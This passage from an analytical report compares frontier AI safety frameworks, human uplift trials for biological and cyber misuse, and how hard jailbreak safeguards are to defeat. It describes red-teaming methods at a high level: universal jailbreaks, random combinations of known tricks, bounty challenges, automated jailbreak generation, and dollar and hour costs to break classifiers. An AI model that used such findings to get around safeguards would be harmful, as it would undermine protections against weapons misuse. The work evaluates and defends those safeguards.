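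OpenAI also dropped a simpler test, rerunning the capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. In principle, this is the most direct check of equivalence, because it shows whether the safeguarded model scores like a weaker one. OpenAI now calls the approach flawed. One problem is that a model that refuses every question on a weapons test scores zero, even if a well-known jailbreak would get it to answer them all.

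OpenAI's framework uses two baselines. To decide whether a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots. When it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Another company's careless release can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient, but not whether an OpenAI model counts as High.

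At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. In both companies, someone who judges whether the safeguards are good enough also runs the business that earns money from the release.

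OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Under the existing text, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The text gives worked examples of safeguards only for High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and judged it fit for release under the existing test, finding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

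In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

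### Other developers and the law

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Like Anthropic's "strong argument", this requires someone to judge the quality of the reasoning.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, since replaced by its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, came closer to requiring equivalence. If a model could significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list, Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to the level it called moderate. In effect, the safeguarded model had to be no more dangerous than one Meta would have released anyway.

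California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but developers choose the thresholds and decide which safeguards are good enough. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. Developers that sign it must write their own definition of acceptable risk in advance and release a model only if they find that the risk meets that definition.

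OpenAI (2026) responded to both in May with a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The companion document applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy.

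The table compares the misuse provisions of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies.

| Framework | Condition | Attacker assumed | Evidence required | Limit on remaining risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Meet the safeguard standard for the threshold reached | For ASL-3, people with basic technical training; most non-state groups for theft | A report arguing that the safeguards meet each criterion | "Acceptable levels", no number | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
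| Anthropic, version 3.4, own plan | Keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones | Not stated separately | Risk Reports every three to six months | None; benefits must justify the risk | The same two; board and trust approval if marginal risk is a major reason |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, industry recommendation | Attackers not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Small teams, then well-resourced teams, then top-tier states | A "strong argument" | No number | Ideally third parties that oversee all developers |
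| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | In biology, novices at High and experts at Critical; in cyber, mostly unspecified | A report on each safeguard's effectiveness and the residual risk | No number | Chief executive or designate, advised by an internal group |

### Why the frameworks have no pass mark

Outside reviewers have criticised this lack of numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the absence of a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated amount of risk that the company will accept.

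These scores are based on the published documents, so a company's real safeguards could be better or worse than its score suggests. They also date from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, again called for quantitative thresholds in its Summer 2026 index.

Developers reply that they can't specify the tests or the safeguards so far ahead. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or what mitigations will then be needed. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI similarly warns readers not to treat its example safeguards as a definitive checklist.

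Anthropic's record partly supports this reply. Its first policy called for a buffer of sixfold further scaling between a tested model and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy and reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline to get better results, and it then extended the interval to six months.

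In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its definition of the point at which AI has automated AI research. It revised the definition again in July, when it said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

But the developers do set numerical thresholds for capabilities. Anthropic will treat research as automated if AI doubles the rate of progress, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These figures determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but neither company has published a comparable figure for when the safeguards are strong enough.

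The developers' reply also fits some numbers better than others. A rule such as "two thousand hours of red-teaming" could become obsolete as soon as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks, but a limit on expected deaths per year wouldn't, because it doesn't depend on any particular test or safeguard. Aviation regulators, for example, can keep the same limit on catastrophic failures even when aircraft designs change completely.

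A numerical limit may be useless for now if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare with it, but the wording that developers have already adopted has the same problem. Judging that a risk is "acceptable", or that attackers are not "significantly more likely" to succeed, also requires some kind of estimate. A numerical limit would at least let outsiders see how much risk the developer was willing to accept and argue about whether it was too much.

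### When rivals are less careful

Anthropic justifies its move away from unilateral promises with a collective-action argument. It says the overall risk to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. A pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

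Whether a pause would backfire depends largely on what users do. Suppose a careful developer's model adds 1 unit of expected harm a year and a careless rival's adds 10. The careful developer then withdraws its model. If the rival uses the extra customers and revenue to grow, and its model adds 12 units as a result, the total rises from 11 to 12. If most users wait and the rival carries on as before, the total falls to 10. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of the size of either effect.

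Every developer can also make this argument. If each one decides that it is more careful than its rivals and should keep going, nobody slows down. Williams and colleagues warned of this race to the bottom in their work on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic's account of its policy suggests another drawback. Anthropic says the policy succeeded in the past partly by forcing different parts of the company to do safety work that conflicted with commercial priorities. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to restrict a model if the standard wasn't met. The new public goals for safety work are "not hard commitments", and if Anthropic misses one, it has to report the failure.

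There is some evidence that a leading developer can slow down by itself, at least briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. This doesn't settle whether a developer can slow down alone, because Anthropic is worried about a pause that could last much longer.

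Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both limited to models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make the full argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection.

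Neither promise covers what may be the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then isn't clearly ahead and can't say that all its competitors are careful. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider a pause in circumstances the promises don't cover.

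If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires Anthropic to set out what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and explain how this affected its assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes the gradual drift that Williams and colleagues feared easier to notice, but doesn't limit how far it can go.

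By contrast, OpenAI's clause on competitors starts with a full requirement and allows the company to lower it if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

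The requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it requires little when the rival's safeguards are very weak. Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search could defeat Grok 4.5's safeguards for about $58. Safeguards that cost $100 to defeat would count as more protective than those.

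## How much a model helps a would-be attacker

A jailbreak is worth $58 to an attacker only if the help it unlocks is useful. Researchers can measure that help with an uplift trial, in which one group gets the model without safeguards and a control group gets only the internet. Both groups attempt a proxy task, which resembles part of an attack but causes no harm, and the researchers compare how well they do.

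The result can be expressed as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give different impressions. If 1% of the control group and 3% of the model group succeed, the model has tripled the success rate but raised it by only two percentage points. A rise from 60% to 62% is also two points, but the ratio is barely above 1. In both cases the model adds two successes per hundred attempts, so the difference is the better guide to expected harm. A ratio is easier to apply to real attacks, where the chance of success without the model may be much lower than in the trial, but only if the model multiplies small and large chances by the same factor.

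### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested biology novices with models from 2025 and seem to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models got over 17% right, against about 5% for those with only the internet, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. The paper's headline figure, that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and odds grow faster than accuracy.

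That is still a large effect. On a test of practical virology, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts without them, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models made no clear difference on a virology design task, but the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of the work a model could have helped with.

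*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers gave 77 of the participants access to the internet and to leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

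Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures slightly favoured the model group. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the control group, just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

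### Why the two results differ

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a test but still contaminate a dish of cells. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see the work done.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models themselves were partly responsible. They studied chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial's DNA-assembly task. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, many requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Hands-on skill had looked like the obstacle because Hong and colleagues had counted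 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, yet only 12 finished the task.

A person can choose the components entirely at a computer, and the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice about that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This makes the trial weaker evidence that novices will still fail with newer models. Better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, however, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

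Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than it sounds. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) think that a novice can learn routine skills in weeks or months, but that the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They rely mainly on their own laboratory experience, but Hong's trial offers some support. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, though far fewer managed the later tasks.

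### Trials by developers

Developers' own trials have mostly been much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of seven AI companies, found only one trial, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a Claude model that had no safeguards. Anthropic has since tested people with far more training.

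To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet.

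Whether this counts as uplift depends on the measure. The model clearly improved the protocols, but a protocol with four critical failures is as unworkable as one with seven. Even the best had two, so nobody produced a workable protocol, with or without the model. Counting critical failures is still useful as an early warning, because a somewhat better model might remove the last few. But the counts are noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor averaged later.

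In tests of the next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic used a beneficial task as the proxy. It paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, or 72.5 on average.

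No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Expert estimates in this field can be badly wrong. In a forecasting study that accompanied Hong's trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which work was theirs. Both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of the missing expertise, but they are too small to show how much.

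The results were less dramatic on harmful tasks. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

Amazon defined in advance what would count as a worrying result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required uplift to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The researchers asked people with little technical training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some worked without it, and some made a plan alone and then revised it with the model. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. Expert-level writing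 from a model may add little if the control group finds equally good material online.

The result also depends on which tools the control group has. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Such a trial measures marginal risk, so equal results could mean either that both models are useless to an attacker or that both are a great help. Reflection acknowledges that 20 people were too few for a statistically significant result.

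### Exploit benchmarks in place of trials

In cybersecurity, testers mostly measure what the model can do by itself, because trials with people are slow and expensive. *BioTIER*, a 2026 benchmark of how models handle biology questions, tests the model directly for the same reasons, and also calls trials with people "ethically constrained". Cyber tests can safely include the harmful act itself, which biologists can't do with a dangerous virus. Testers copy a real program with a known flaw, let the model attack it, and have software check whether the attack worked.

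If a model can carry out a whole attack on its own, its score is also a fair guide to what an unskilled user could do with it, but people often don't use these models that way. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their work. A novice might therefore get worse results than the benchmark suggests, and a skilled team might get better ones. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports one user's claim that Mythos finds more than earlier models even with a weaker prompt, which would narrow the gap for novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) offers more direct evidence by following a novice with AI help in a hacking competition, but a single case can't establish an average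 effect.

The most thorough public review of Mythos Preview's hacking ability is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development (writing an attack that takes advantage of a flaw), where the improvement was clear.

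Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models was much less clear in finding flaws. Existing benchmarks were too easy to show differences between the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws recorded by 21 organisations. In May, a month after Anthropic gave its partners access, the number of serious flaws recorded was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners may just have searched harder. At curl, a heavily audited software project that had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

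The improvement in exploit development could help an attacker even without an improvement in finding flaws. When a software company publishes a fix, it reveals that the flaw exists, and a hospital that hasn't installed the fix remains exposed. An attacker who can write an exploit faster leaves the hospital less time to install the fix.

Still, "seven months ahead of trend" compares a model with other models, and can't be converted directly into the days an attacker would save or the extra hospitals they would breach. Real targets also have defences that tests may lack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn notes that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

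### How far the evidence reaches

A proxy task leaves out much of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. Developers can reply that a proxy doesn't need to cover everything. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tests aimed at bottlenecks, the steps that experts think stop most attackers. If novices can't get past such a step even with the model, the model's help with other steps matters less. This argument holds only if the test targets the right bottleneck, and Rodriguez's reanalysis shows how easily researchers can mistake bad advice for a lack of manual skill.

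Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities. Specialists are also better placed to catch a model's mistakes. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. There is also evidence that skilled people are seeking this kind of help. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases of possible support for biological weapons development between December and August. In two of them, researchers wanted help enhancing dangerous viruses. Anthropic said that significant dual-use research was linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

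Novices are worth testing because they far outnumber trained biologists and a model might give them an ability they lack entirely. In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite, more than 100 national security experts named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. These reasons don't justify testing only novices, yet none of the trials above put trained biologists in a laboratory.

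Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. An old trial that finds uplift still provides a rough minimum, assuming newer models are at least as helpful, but one that finds none is much less useful. Developers can update a finding of no uplift by comparing old and new models on benchmarks. This works only if benchmark scores track what people can do with the model, which the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt.

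Small samples make it easy to miss real effects. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of its kind, but at the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Researchers can get more information from each participant by counting completed steps or critical failures, but neither is the same as success. Expert ratings also vary. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying so heavily on a few experts and for not involving third parties, but agrees that the model probably remains below the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

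Finally, participants may not get the best out of a model, a problem known as poor elicitation. In Zhang and Knight's trial, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In Hong's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. The trials are still a reasonable measure of what a real novice could do alone in a few weeks, since that person would be just as clumsy with the model. But a determined attacker could practise for longer or recruit someone who uses AI well, as Anthropic did for its crop exercise. Practice might help less than expected, though, since the heaviest users in Hong's trial did no better at cell culture than the others.

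### What a safeguard would have to cancel

These results leave a wide range for how much safeguards would have to offset, even before anyone estimates the number of attackers or the damage they could do. For the core laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is that models multiply the success rate by 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the control group's 6.6% success rate, that is about two extra successes per hundred attempts. Across the full range, safeguards would have to prevent between zero and about nine. For the computer-based tasks, they would have to offset about twelve extra correct answers per hundred.

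Epoch AI lists a cybersecurity benchmark of complete attacks on which Mythos 5 succeeded in 37% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 17%. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, falls back to Opus 4.8 when it detects a risky request. If it detected every such request, an attacker would get none of Mythos 5's twenty-point advantage but would still get whatever help Opus 4.8 gives.

The uncertainty matters most under the offset reading, which depends directly on how much effort the model saves. If the crop exercise is a fair guide to a harmful project of similar difficulty, the graders' estimates imply that the model saves a pair between 38 and 93 working days. Suppose the pair needed 60 days to find a jailbreak. The safeguards would match the model's capability on the low estimate but fall well short on the high one, so the developer would not know whether it had met the condition even if it had measured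 the 60 days perfectly.

Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training. From this, Anthropic could decide that the model needed stronger safeguards, but not how strong they had to be. A developer that plans for the top of the range of plausible uplift will probably block more legitimate research than necessary, while one that plans for the middle runs a real risk that its safeguards are too weak.

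## How hard safeguards are to get around

The 60 days that the pair needed to find a jailbreak in the example above were an assumption. Testers estimate the real figure by attacking the safeguards, and they report the share of attacks blocked, the hours of work, the dollars spent or the bounties claimed. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a developer's claim that its safeguards are robust means little unless it names the measure.

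### What the tests measure

The easiest test is to run a fixed set of attacks and count how many fail. Because every model faces the same attacks, testers can compare many models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, covers 54 models this way in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

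An average block rate doesn't show how the successful attacks are distributed across methods. Suppose testers try 100 methods on ten questions each, and the system blocks 990 of the 1,000 attempts, or 99%. The ten successes could come from ten different methods that each worked once, which would leave an attacker little to reuse, or from a single method that worked on all ten questions, which would be a universal jailbreak.

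The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is a closer measure of how hard safeguards are to evade, but it depends heavily on who is looking. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on Grok 4.5, 63 (about 6%) were universal in at least one domain. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 combinations of the same tricks, and 385 (77%) were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%.

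Bounty programmes come closest to imitating many real attackers with different skills, but their results also depend on the size of the reward and who chooses to take part.

Testers can also measure how useful the model's answers are after a bypass. A jailbreak that gets past the filter but produces a vague or wrong answer doesn't help the attacker much. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, much as security teams already grade software flaws.

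### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the filters learn from them. Anthropic used one filter for requests and another for answers.

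To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), an average of about 26 hours each. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

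One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier and excluded it. Excluding it is fair if the aim is to judge the classifier, but an attacker could have used the fault just as well. The Frontier Model Forum says developers test safeguards both separately and together, partly to catch problems that appear only in combination.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unsafeguarded model's answers. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. They think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

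The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of success at each of ten steps and needed all ten, the chance of completing them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

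This calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently and that the attacker can't get missing information from a textbook or another model. It also suits biological attacks better than cyberattacks. Someone breaking into a hospital's network may need only one working exploit, so Willison's objection is stronger for cyberattacks.

The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To fix this, Anthropic built a second system with smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and were trained on many more harmless examples. This system blocked over 95% of a fixed set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. It raised the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

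The bounty hunters never attacked this second system, so no system in the paper both withstood thousands of hours of expert attack and refused almost nothing.

Anthropic ran a public challenge in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

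Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. The first reason applies less to an expert, who can often judge an answer by reading it, and to an intruder, who can run the code.

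### The second generation

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first was their own version of the original pair of classifiers. The second replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To save computing, the third used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. The fourth, a production-grade system, used a linear probe for the screening, passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and combined the scores of the probe and the stronger classifier to decide whether to block.

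The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unsafeguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
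| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most certain improvement. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand (the top of a 95% interval), which is higher than the rate measured for the original pair. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds, and the systems guarded different models.

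The testing times support the same conclusion, with similar caveats. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks for the original pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the production-grade system in about 1,736 hours, although finding its one high-risk vulnerability took only 30 hours.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort. The count of zero therefore partly reflected who had taken part. It also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. In these results, Cunningham and colleagues require an attack to work on all eight questions, while Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in a domain. An attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would not meet the first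 definition but could meet the second.

Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to Claude Opus 4 on a multiple-choice science test, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage and the second removed about half. But a developer can't rely on this loss of accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as an unsafeguarded model's.

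### How expert time has changed

The best-known figures on how long safeguards take to break come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its testers broke the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

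Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the difference between them may have more to do with the developer than the date. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. He also says that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The fortyfold increase is good evidence that a developer can make jailbreaks much harder to find in a domain where it invests heavily, but weak evidence about safeguards in general. It is particularly weak for cyberattack, where developers can't block as much without hindering defenders.

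These are hours of expert work, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Automation could narrow that gap. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 1,500 attacks that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left automated methods that adapt to their target out of their comparison because of the expense, though they say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

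### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

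If 300 attempts to get around a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, though it may be far lower, or even zero. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 attackers trying once each would succeed about 100 times. To lower the bound to one expected success among 10,000 attackers, the testers would need 30,000 attempts with no successes.

The same reasoning applies to hours. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours. The later public challenge produced one clear case in about 3,700 hours. The two results don't conflict, even if one ignores the differences between the tests.

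In their announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues report finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on their failed attacks, they estimate that finding one would cost at least $14,000. The true cost could be much higher. The estimate also depends on how long the testers kept going. If they had run twice as many attacks and all had failed, it would have risen without any change to the safeguards.

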